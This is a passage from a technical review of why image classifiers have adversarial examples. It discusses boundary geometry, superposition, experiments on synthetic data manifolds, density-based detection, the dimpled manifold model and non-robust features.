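Larger balls reduce the number of training points needed. With balls of radius r, it is enough for every point on the manifold to lie within r − ε of a training point, where ε is the radius of the tube. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, works with gaps twice as large. An input in the tube is at most ε from its own class's manifold and at least 2r − ε from any other class's. If every point on the manifold is within δ of a training point of its class, the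 input is within ε + δ of a training point with the correct label. The classifier is therefore right if ε + δ is below 2r − ε, or δ is below 2(r − ε). For parallel flat surfaces of k dimensions, the ball method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour classifier, or 1,024 times as many when k is 20.

Experiments with two parallel planes agreed with this. Adversarial training on 450 points left errors within distance 1 of the planes, and these became easier for an attacker to find as codimension grew. Even with 6,498 points, the network was less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. On MNIST images altered to fool an adversarially trained network, the network's accuracy fell to 0%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78%. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it too, with images that began to look like other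 digits.

The covering argument assumes that the classifier may assign any label outside the balls, but adversarial training gives real networks some robustness on images outside the training set. A network's weights determine how it labels the space outside the balls.

### Weights that training never changes

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model*, proposed that trained boundaries cling to the data manifold. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that boundaries can lie close to the data when the manifold is a flat subspace P. Their network has d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons:

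N(x) = Σ uᵢ σ(wᵢ·x).

The sign of N(x) is the label. The ReLU function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron is active only when wᵢ·x is positive. The coordinates of each weight vector wᵢ start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d. Each output weight uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m, and training changes only the wᵢ.

For a training input xⱼ with label yⱼ, the gradient of the loss L with respect to wᵢ is

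L′(yⱼN(xⱼ)) · yⱼ · uᵢ · σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) · xⱼ.

Everything before the final xⱼ is a single number, so the gradient is a multiple of the training input. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a combination of training inputs to wᵢ. If the training inputs all lie in P, so does the total change to wᵢ, and the part of wᵢ orthogonal to P keeps its random starting value. Similarly, a linear classifier with score ax + by that starts with b = 10 and trains only on data with y = 0 still has b = 10 at the end. A linear support vector machine avoids this problem because its weight vector is a combination of training inputs, with no random part.

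These leftover weights make the score change quickly when an input moves off P. Let ℓ be the number of dimensions orthogonal to P, and suppose k neurons are active at a data point. The orthogonal part of the score's gradient is then a sum of k independent random vectors, and the length of this sum is typically √(kℓ/(md)). Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

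In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance. If the images lay exactly in those 216 dimensions and half the neurons were active, the typical gradient length would be 0.68. If the gradient stayed constant, an orthogonal change of about 1.5 would then reduce a score of 1 to zero. By comparison, an input whose coordinates are all around 1 has a length of about 55.

The gradient may change as the input moves, because neurons switch on and off, so Melamed and colleagues use a different direction. To flip a positive label, they add up the orthogonal parts of all the weight vectors with negative output weights and subtract those with positive ones. Moving in this direction changes each neuron's input in two ways. The neuron's own weights contribute a change proportional to ℓ/d, and the other neurons' weights add interference of about √(ℓm)/d. When ℓ is much larger than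 m, the contribution from the neuron's own weights dominates. Neurons that lower the score then receive more input and neurons that raise it receive less, so the label eventually flips. The opposite direction flips negative labels. Neither direction depends on the particular input.

The length of the change is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights favour the other label. If k′ is a quarter of m and ℓ is close to d, this is about 45 times the score. Training almost stops once the scores are large enough, so for the data points with the smallest scores, |N(x)| grows no faster than a power of log d. The length of an input with coordinates around 1 grows as √d, so the required change becomes relatively small in very high dimensions.

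At the size of CIFAR-10, the guarantee is weak. The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden neurons when d is 3,072. A change of 45 times the score is also not small compared with an input of length 55. The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace and that training uses ordinary gradient descent on only the first layer. Real images vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so training changes the weights in those directions too. Optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately, such as Adam, can also move weights out of the subspace.

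Melamed and colleagues prove that two remedies reduce the orthogonal gradient. The first is to start with smaller weights. Reducing their standard deviation from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) limits the orthogonal gradient to 1/√d. The second is L2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, including those the data never affect. If that fraction is 0.0001 and d is 3,072, the gradient falls to the same limit after about 44,000 steps. These results limit the gradient at a data point but don't guarantee a minimum distance to the boundary. In an experiment with three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights moved the boundary further away for unrestricted attacks but made almost no difference to attacks confined to the 32 dimensions.

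### Boundaries before training

A network with random weights already has a boundary close to most inputs. In a linear classifier whose weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the score on a d-dimensional input x is typically about ||x||, and the length of the weight vector is about √d. The distance from x to the boundary is therefore about ||x||/√d. For d = 3,072, this is about 1.8% of the input's length.

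Between 2020 and 2022, several groups proved similar results for fully connected networks, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended them to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. The proof uses the fact that a random first layer has no preferred direction, so rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new weights. If each label covers a substantial share of the rotated versions of an input, an isoperimetric inequality implies that nearly every rotated version is close to one with the other label. Therefore, for any fixed input, nearly every draw of the weights gives a network that has an adversarial example near that input.

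For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs and an odd activation function (σ(−x) = −σ(x)), Daniely's formula guarantees with 95% probability that an adversarial example exists within a distance of 20% of the input's length. The later layers can be anything independent of the first. For ReLU networks, the theorem requires a fixed number of layers. The proof doesn't show how to find the adversarial example.

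*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, with a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step of order ||x||/√d flips the label, where d now counts all the input's coordinates. This distance matches the linear case up to a constant. The proof shows that the score is usually at most some constant a, that the gradient's length is at least some constant C, and that the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient downhill for that distance therefore lowers the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score changes sign. A slightly longer argument proves the result for a single straight step.

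This theorem also assumes a fixed number of layers that don't widen too much and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Both convolutional results are informative only if each position in the image holds many values, but a pixel in a colour photograph holds three. Neither result covers networks after training. In Melamed and colleagues' subspace case, however, training leaves the relevant random weights unchanged.

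### When training misses a robust network

Training can also produce a fragile network without leftover random weights. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) study two-layer ReLU networks whose training inputs are nearly orthogonal. If training continues forever in infinitely small steps, it favours networks with high scores relative to the size of their weights. Vardi et al. prove that every network this training can converge to is vulnerable to small changes in the input, even in cases where a robust network would also fit the data.

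Getting high scores from small weights can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the training data. Suppose there are 100 orthogonal training inputs, each of length 100, in 10,000 dimensions. A linear classifier can multiply each input by its label, add the results and divide by 10,000 to get its weight vector. Every training input then has a score of 1 or −1. The weight vector has a length of 0.1, so each training input is 10 away from the boundary. A network could instead give each training input its own neuron, which becomes active only when an input is more than halfway towards that training input. Its boundary would be 50 away from each training input, but it would need larger weights.

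In the networks that Vardi and colleagues analyse, each hidden neuron's weight vector is a combination of training inputs. The sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, is a direction that increases the input to every neuron with a positive output weight and decreases the input to every neuron with a negative one. Moving a training input far enough along or against this direction flips the network's label for it. Melamed and colleagues point out that this theorem strictly limits the number of training inputs and how correlated they can be, and that it covers attacks only on those inputs. Real training sets are large and contain many similar images, and real networks are trained for a limited time.

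### Features that share directions

Another explanation concerns how networks represent features. Researchers often treat a feature, such as the presence of fur, as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 orthogonal directions, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works when few features are active at once, because the interference between them is then small.

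An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose 99 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2, meaning activating one of them by 1 appears to activate the target by 0.2. Activating all 99 by 0.05 each then adds 0.99 to the target's apparent activation, although the l2 length of the change is only about 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In the networks they compared in detail, it roughly halved the average interference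 between features.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a full-sized image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because nobody can yet control superposition in such a network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a few features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Images made by projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as clean images did. For the fast gradient sign method, the ratio was only 1.02.

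Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. This let them recompute the correct label after every attack. When a linear network had fewer dimensions than classes, the attacks closely matched the direction predicted from its weights, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement alone is weak evidence for superposition, since the exact formula for linear classifiers predicts it for any weights. But when the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that flipped the network's label also changed the correct label.

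Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence was strongly correlated, the networks arranged the classes almost identically, and 98% transferred. The leftover random weights in Melamed and colleagues' proof would not make attacks transfer, because networks with independent random starts have unrelated leftover weights. Attacks on real image classifiers often transfer, so leftover weights can't be the only cause of these attacks.

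Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. They measured how well the overlaps between classes in that layer predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target. With two dimensions in the layer, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.89 and clean accuracy was only 59%. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16 and clean accuracy was 89%. Attacks still succeeded when the layer was wider, so class overlap in that layer explains little about those attacks. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. They expect attacks that exploit superposition to leave the data manifold, because natural images don't activate features in the combinations these attacks use.

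The two explanations seem to conflict over regularisation, but they may be compatible. In Melamed and colleagues' setting, L2 regularisation removes leftover weights and reduces the orthogonal gradient. Weight decay is a closely related penalty. Increasing it from 0.1 to 2.0 in Stevinson and colleagues' transformers without a narrow layer reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and raised the correlation between class overlaps and attacks from 0.14 to 0.79. This correlation describes which classes an attack affects, not how far the boundary is from the data. Stronger regularisation could therefore make attacks harder while also making them follow the overlaps more closely.

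## Experiments on whether adversarial examples leave the data distribution

Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, so the clearest tests of whether adversarial examples leave the training distribution use artificial data. Researchers who generate their own data can confine an attack to inputs that the distribution produces, compute the correct label of every changed input, and draw as many training examples as they like. With photographs, they first have to estimate the distribution, and the estimate may be too crude to judge the tiny changes an attack makes.

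### Errors on concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Every input lies exactly on one of the spheres, and all points on a sphere are equally likely. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new points.

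Their attack is projected gradient descent with one change. After each step, it rescales the point to its original length, which puts it back on its sphere. The correct label therefore stays the same however far the point moves. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Since every point on a sphere is equally likely, a test of an input's probability could not distinguish these errors from other points on the sphere.

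A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, and after a rotation of the coordinates it assigns a point z to the outer sphere when

Σ αᵢzᵢ² > 1.

The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly if and only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on 50 million points, all of them were in this range. After training on one million, well over half were outside it, but the network still made no errors on 20 million random points.

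For example, suppose half the coefficients are 0.4 and the other half are 1.2, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so it scores about 0.8. A typical point on the outer sphere scores about 1.35, so typical points on both spheres are classified correctly. A point on the inner sphere scores above 1 only if the second group holds more than 75% of its squared length, which happens for about one random point in 10¹⁷. But an attacker can reach such a point by rotating a typical point 15 degrees, a distance of 0.26.

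Ordinary training can even create such errors. Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network with correct coefficients and continued training it. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

They also proved a limit like the one for images with noise. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. For n = 500, the limit is 0.10 when μ is 1%, and 0.23 when μ is one in ten million. They trained 60 networks of three designs, with training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and the distances they measured were close to the limit. On this dataset, developers can increase the average distance substantially only by making errors much rarer.

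On handwritten digits, by contrast, a network's errors were much closer to the images than the geometry of the digits required. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3.

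### Curves that may cross themselves

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) uses a task that people can also do, in which a classifier decides whether a curve in a 60-by-60 image crosses itself. In the paper's SineNet dataset, each curve is a sum of 300 waves with 1,200 random parameters, called latent variables. A program computes 100 points along the curve, works out the correct label from them, and draws the image. An attacker can follow the network's gradient back through the drawing step and change the curve instead of individual pixels.

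A network trained on 66 million of these images labelled 98.75% of test images correctly. An attack on the pixels with an l2 limit of 0.15, which makes changes that are very hard to see, reduced this to 12.86%. Kindermans and Staats then confined the search to the manifold by attacking the latent variables instead. They tried nine attack sizes and recomputed the correct label each time. Even the most effective size left accuracy at 94.8%.

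The few remaining errors were mostly hard cases. Of the images that the network misclassified without any attack, 53% were within a latent distance of 0.01875 of a curve whose correct label was different, compared with about 6% of all test images. Errors from the latent attack were closer to the true dividing line than typical images, though not as close as ordinary test errors. The pixel attack worked on almost any image, including curves with an obvious crossing.

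The figure of 94.8% is an upper bound, and probably a loose one for large changes. The attack did not try to preserve the correct label, so it often ended at a curve that really belonged to the other class and that the network labelled correctly. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that it also missed many errors. Of the latent variables, 900 are standard Gaussians and 300 are uniform between 0 and 2π. Each uniform variable can be written as a function of a Gaussian one that stretches distances by a factor of at most √(2π), or about 2.5. With a test error of 1.25%, at least

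Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.0125) + 4.8/2.5) ≈ 37%

of latent codes must then lie within 4.8 of an error. That was the largest size tested, and the attack caused errors on at most 5.2% of images. Changes that large can redraw the curve visibly, however, and the inequality says almost nothing about small ones.

In a second experiment, Kindermans and Staats trained a network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel, which they describe as inflating the manifold until it includes the attacked images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This fits the off-manifold explanation, but it also fits Ford and colleagues' argument that a network that makes fewer errors on noisy images has a more distant decision boundary. The defence worked less well at a higher resolution of 120 by 120, where accuracy was 88.52% with an attack limit of 0.30, which allows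 the same change per pixel.

### Attacks on letters and ordinary test errors

Stutz and colleagues measured the direction in which attacks leave a known manifold. They drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. After an ordinary attack with an l-infinity limit of 0.3, they searched for the image closest to the attacked one that the same letter and font could produce, and it was almost always the original test image. The attacked image was therefore about as far from the manifold as from the original, which means the attack left the manifold almost at a right angle.

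A random change to an image would also be nearly at right angles to the manifold. The search varied only six transformation parameters, while the images have 784 pixels, so a random change typically has about √(6/784), or 9%, of its length along the manifold. The right angle confirms that these adversarial examples are off the manifold, but it doesn't show that the network is unusually sensitive in those directions.

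As the number of training images drawn from P grew from 250 to 40,000, test error fell, and so did the success rate of attacks that stayed on the manifold by changing only the transformation parameters. The success rate of ordinary attacks, which leave the manifold, barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors that an attacker has searched for. Training on such examples also improved accuracy on unaltered images, especially when there were few training images.

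The pattern was similar for handwritten characters and, less clearly, for pictures of clothing. Those experiments had to use a generator to approximate the manifold, and some of the generator's outputs were not realistic.

### Rendered scenes

On-manifold errors are easy to find when the classifier is weak. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about 500,000 images of three-dimensional objects in 11 categories, drawing the camera and lighting settings from known ranges. Their attack starts from a correctly classified image and varies those settings within the same ranges, so the training distribution could have produced every image it generates.

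The attack caused a ResNet18 to make an error in 71% of cases by changing the camera, with an average change of 1.83% of the available range. Changing the lights caused an error in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. A vision transformer was more vulnerable to camera changes, which caused an error in 85% of cases.

The ResNet18 labelled only 75% of ordinary test images correctly, and the vision transformer only 58%. Their errors were spread over the whole range of camera positions with no clear pattern. When classifiers misclassify at least a quarter of random images, it isn't surprising that most of the other images have a misclassified one nearby. The experiment shows that an attacker can succeed without leaving the distribution, but it provides little evidence about classifiers that rarely err.

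Madan and colleagues also tested networks with over 99% accuracy on a much simpler task. Each input came from one of two cubes, with every coordinate between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. The attack found errors inside the cubes near almost every test point until the training set reached a critical size. Raising the number of dimensions from 20 to 100 increased that size almost 100-fold, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million training points were not enough. The result also depended on the random starting weights: near the critical size in 20 dimensions, one network resisted most attacks, but retraining it from new weights gave networks that the attack defeated 99% of the time.

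### Why the spheres and the curves give different results

An attack confined to the manifold finds errors near typical points on the spheres, but the same restriction stops most attacks on the curves. Several differences between the two datasets could explain this.

| | Spheres | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions | 500 | 3,600 |
| Manifold dimensions | 499 | at most 200 |
| Codimension | 1 | at least 3,400 |
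| Training examples | 50 million | 66 million |
| Errors on ordinary test inputs | none in 20 million | 1.25% |
| Do the classes meet on the manifold? | no | yes |

The two coordinates of 100 points determine each image, so the curves have a codimension of at least 3,400. There are thousands of directions in which the training data don't vary, and the proofs about codimension give reason to expect errors in those directions. A sphere, by contrast, has only one direction off the manifold, along the radius. An attacker who moves outwards from the inner sphere soon approaches the outer one, where the other label is correct. Nearly all the directions in which the network can make errors lie along the sphere.

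The amount of data is similar, but 50 million points cover a 499-dimensional sphere very thinly. When Gilmer and colleagues used fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. Madan and colleagues found the same dependence on dimension with their cubes. Networks trained on fewer curves would also make more on-manifold errors, since one trained on about 33,000 curves had an ordinary test accuracy of only 89.35%.

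The experiments also differ in what counts as a successful attack on the manifold. Every point on a sphere has the same correct label, so any change in the network's label is an error, however far the attack moves the input. The two classes of curves share one connected manifold, and an attack that moves towards the other class soon reaches curves that belong to it, so many changes of label are correct. The network's errors cluster near the true boundary between the classes, far from most images, which is why a network with a much higher test error can be harder to attack on the manifold.

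The results are therefore compatible. Photographs, like the curves, have high codimension, which makes off-manifold errors easy to find. But photograph datasets are much smaller than the SineNet training set, so classifiers trained on them should also have many on-manifold errors.

### Estimating the probability of natural images

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested whether adversarial images are improbable under the training distribution. They trained a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole image. They then ranked each new image's likelihood among those of the N training images. If T training images are no more likely than the new image, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1), so an image less likely than all 50,000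 training images has a p-value of about 0.00002.

Attacks with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 systematically lowered the likelihood that the PixelCNN assigned to images, although it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood but reduced accuracy much less, so low likelihood alone does not make an image adversarial.

Song and colleagues also shifted attacked images slightly towards higher likelihood before classifying them, which raised accuracy under the strongest attack they used from 32% to 70%. This suggests that the improbable part of the attack's change caused many of the errors, though Kindermans and Staats note that later attacks defeated the defence.

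Likelihoods magnify small differences in high dimensions. If encoding an image takes an extra 0.01 bits for each of its 3,072 colour values, the image is about 1.8 billion times less likely. This makes ordinary attacks easy to detect. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), a likelihood threshold caught 99.7% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate, but an attacker who knew the density model could make misclassified images with higher likelihoods than the originals.

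Those images may be atypical of P. A 500-dimensional standard Gaussian has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all its samples lie about 22 units from it. Similarly, an image can have a high likelihood even though P almost never produces images like it. The density model may also assign the wrong likelihood to images unlike its training data.

Other researchers compare whole batches of inputs. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used a test based on maximum mean discrepancy, which looks for the function, within a fixed family, whose average differs most between two batches. On handwritten digits, Android malware and medical records, about 50 adversarial inputs were often enough for the test to distinguish them from training data. Later work found that the test could miss attacks. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in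 *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, restored its ability to detect them, partly by training a neural network to learn which differences to look for.

These tests show that adversarial examples as a group have a different distribution from natural data, but not that each one is off-distribution. A batch of normal photographs would fail the same test if they were all of horses. Grosse and colleagues argue that the distributions must differ, because otherwise the classifier would label adversarial examples correctly. But a batch made up only of ordinary test errors would also differ in distribution from natural data, even though every input in it came from P.

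### The dimpled manifold model

The dimpled manifold model of Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel gives a geometric picture of how training produces off-manifold errors. In a three-dimensional illustration, all natural images lie on a flat sheet in the middle of a box, with cats and guacamole scattered across it. The decision boundary is nearly parallel to the sheet and very close to it, rather than a vertical wall between the two classes. It has a shallow dimple below each group of cats and a shallow bump above each group of guacamole. Points above the boundary are labeled "cat" and points below it "guacamole", so an attacker can change a cat's label by moving the image slightly downwards, without making it look any more like guacamole.

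They propose that training first pulls the boundary towards the sheet and then forms the dimples. Small networks trained on points from a line or a plane visibly did this. For a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the proposal, although the distance was already small before training, as the theorems about random weights suggest.

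To test the model on real images, the researchers approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Slightly changing each number in an image's code and decoding the result gives the approximate directions of the manifold near that image. The codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet.

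Shamir and colleagues then ran attacks that could move only along these directions or only at right angles to them. The table gives the average l2 distance to an adversarial example. Its last two columns show the factor by which staying on the manifold increases this distance and, for comparison, √(n/k), the factor by which the distance increases when an attack on a linear classifier is confined to a random set of k directions out of n.

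| Dataset | Any direction | Off-manifold only | On-manifold only | On-manifold ÷ any | √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

An attacker who has to stay on the manifold needs changes about four to six times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, while one who has to leave it needs changes that are barely longer. But limiting the attacker to the same number of random directions would lengthen the changes by a similar factor. Staying on the manifold lengthened them more than that only on CIFAR-10. Likewise, unrestricted attacks were closer to a right angle with the manifold than random changes were on CIFAR-10, but not on MNIST or ImageNet. Attacks may leave the manifold mainly because most directions do. That makes the result no less useful to an attacker,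 but makes it weaker evidence that training makes networks especially sensitive off the manifold.

The estimated manifold is also rough. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88, about 26 times the length of the attack perturbation. By this measure, natural images are much further from the estimated manifold than the attacks move them, although the manifold's estimated local directions could still be approximately right. The autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also covered only two classes each.

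On-manifold changes looked more meaningful than off-manifold changes, which looked like faint noise. One on-manifold change opened the loops of an 8, making it look more like a 2. Another turned the grass around a plane blue as the network's label changed from plane to ship.

### Learning from adversarial examples with wrong labels

If adversarial changes were only noise in directions that real data never use, a network should learn nothing about real images from them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that it can learn a great deal. Their experiment had four steps:

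1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and change the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the changed image with the target class. A person would see a dog with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network only on these images and labels, then test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The table shows the new network's accuracy. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

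| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, an image's visible content is almost unrelated to its new label, so the network has to learn mainly from the attack's small changes. An attack might also shift visible features slightly towards the target, and Gabriel Goh found that a network could gain a little accuracy from this leakage.

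The version with fixed targets rules out leakage as the main explanation. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns the visible features of dogs will call real dogs cats, which lowers its test accuracy. The new network still classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered images of the target class.

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish robustly useful features from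 non-robust ones.

In the earlier example, y was always zero, so including it made the classifier sign(x + 10y) fragile without improving its accuracy. Suppose instead that the two classes have averages of (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Both coordinates vary independently around these averages, with standard deviations of 1 for x and 0.05 for y. A classifier that uses only x is 84% accurate. The most accurate classifier is sign(x + 40y), at 98.7%, because y varies so little within each class that it predicts the class better than x does. But the class averages are only 0.125 from this classifier's boundary.

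The nearest boundary point to (1, 0.1) is about (0.997, −0.025). About 4% of the first class's inputs are at least as unusual for that class as this point, so it is not especially strange. An attack on a non-robust feature can therefore stay within the distribution. Just beyond the boundary, the other class is more likely, although an observer who can see only x would call the new label a mistake.

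In a separate experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. To replace each image, they altered an unrelated one until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as the original. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a network with considerable robust accuracy on the original test set. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one, the final network had almost no robustness.

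None of this proves that the attacked images belong to the training distribution. P may almost never produce a dog with a faint pattern typical of cats, even if dogs and such patterns are common separately. Also, not all adversarial examples contain useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that did not transfer between networks and could not teach a new network to classify real images.

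### The geometric reply

Shamir and colleagues explain, without appealing to predictive patterns, why training on wrong labels succeeds. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below each cat and ε above each guacamole. The attack moves cats down by 2ε and guacamoles up by 2ε, and the experimenters swap the labels. The second network must then place its boundary above the lowered cats, which are now labeled "guacamole". If the boundary passes ε above them, it is again ε below the original cats. The same reasoning applies to guacamoles in the opposite direction. The two networks therefore have nearly the same boundary, and the second one labels unaltered images correctly.

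This depends on how deep the second network's dimples are. Its training data require only that the boundary be somewhere above the lowered cats. If the boundary were more than 2ε above them, the network would label real cats as guacamole. Under the model, shallow dimples are easier to form, which is a reason to expect them here, but Shamir and colleagues support this step with a diagram, not measurements of the second network.

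They regard the two accounts as complementary and associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions. This is consistent if "off-manifold" means directions in which images vary only slightly. An autoencoder with a short code discards such directions, but they can still contain information about the class, as y does in the example with 98.7% accuracy. If the data don't vary at all in a direction, there is nothing to learn from it, and the two accounts differ.

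The transfer of adversarial examples between networks supports the view that these examples exploit predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues expect transfer because networks trained on similar data should learn similar patterns, whereas Shamir and colleagues leave it as an open problem. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on adversarial examples made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's attacks more often fooled the designs that learned more from these examples. The effect of correlated data on transfer in Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task also supports this view.

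An experiment on data with a known manifold could distinguish the two accounts more directly. Suppose all the data lie in a flat subspace, as in the proof by Melamed and colleagues, and an attacker changes inputs only at right angles to it. Those changes cannot contain any pattern that occurs in real data. If a new network trained on the changed inputs and their wrong labels still classified unaltered inputs well, predictive features could not explain its accuracy. That result would support the dimpled manifold model, while the opposite result would count against it.

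## Measured distances from natural images to the boundary

When an attack changes a network's label for a photograph, the length of the change limits how far away the decision boundary can be. There may still be a closer boundary point that the attack missed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, already faced this problem. To find the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen label, they minimised

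c‖r‖ + loss(x + r),

with the loss computed for the chosen label. They adjusted c to get a change just large enough to work. This method finds the nearest boundary point if the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the search can stop at a point that isn't the nearest.

Searching along a fixed direction can also miss the first crossing. Researchers who test points at intervals may step over a thin region with another label, and if the line crosses the boundary several times, a binary search may end at any of the crossings. Measured distances are therefore upper bounds on the true distances. This can make comparisons between networks misleading, because a network on which the attack works badly will appear to have a larger margin than it has.

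### Isolated pockets or large regions

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example close to every image they tried. For one small network trained on MNIST, changes with an average l2 length of 1.6 reduced accuracy on the training images from 100% to zero. Random noise with about five times that length caused errors on only 5% of those images. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

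But random noise would also miss a large error region with a nearby edge, because only a small part of a random change points towards that edge. To distinguish pockets from large regions, researchers have to examine the inputs around an adversarial example.

In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) attacked a defence called region classification. It labels 100 random points in a small cube around the input and returns the most common label, so it should correct any error confined to a tiny region. The defence gave the right label to 95% of MNIST digits and 71% of CIFAR-10 images that an ordinary attack had moved just across the boundary.

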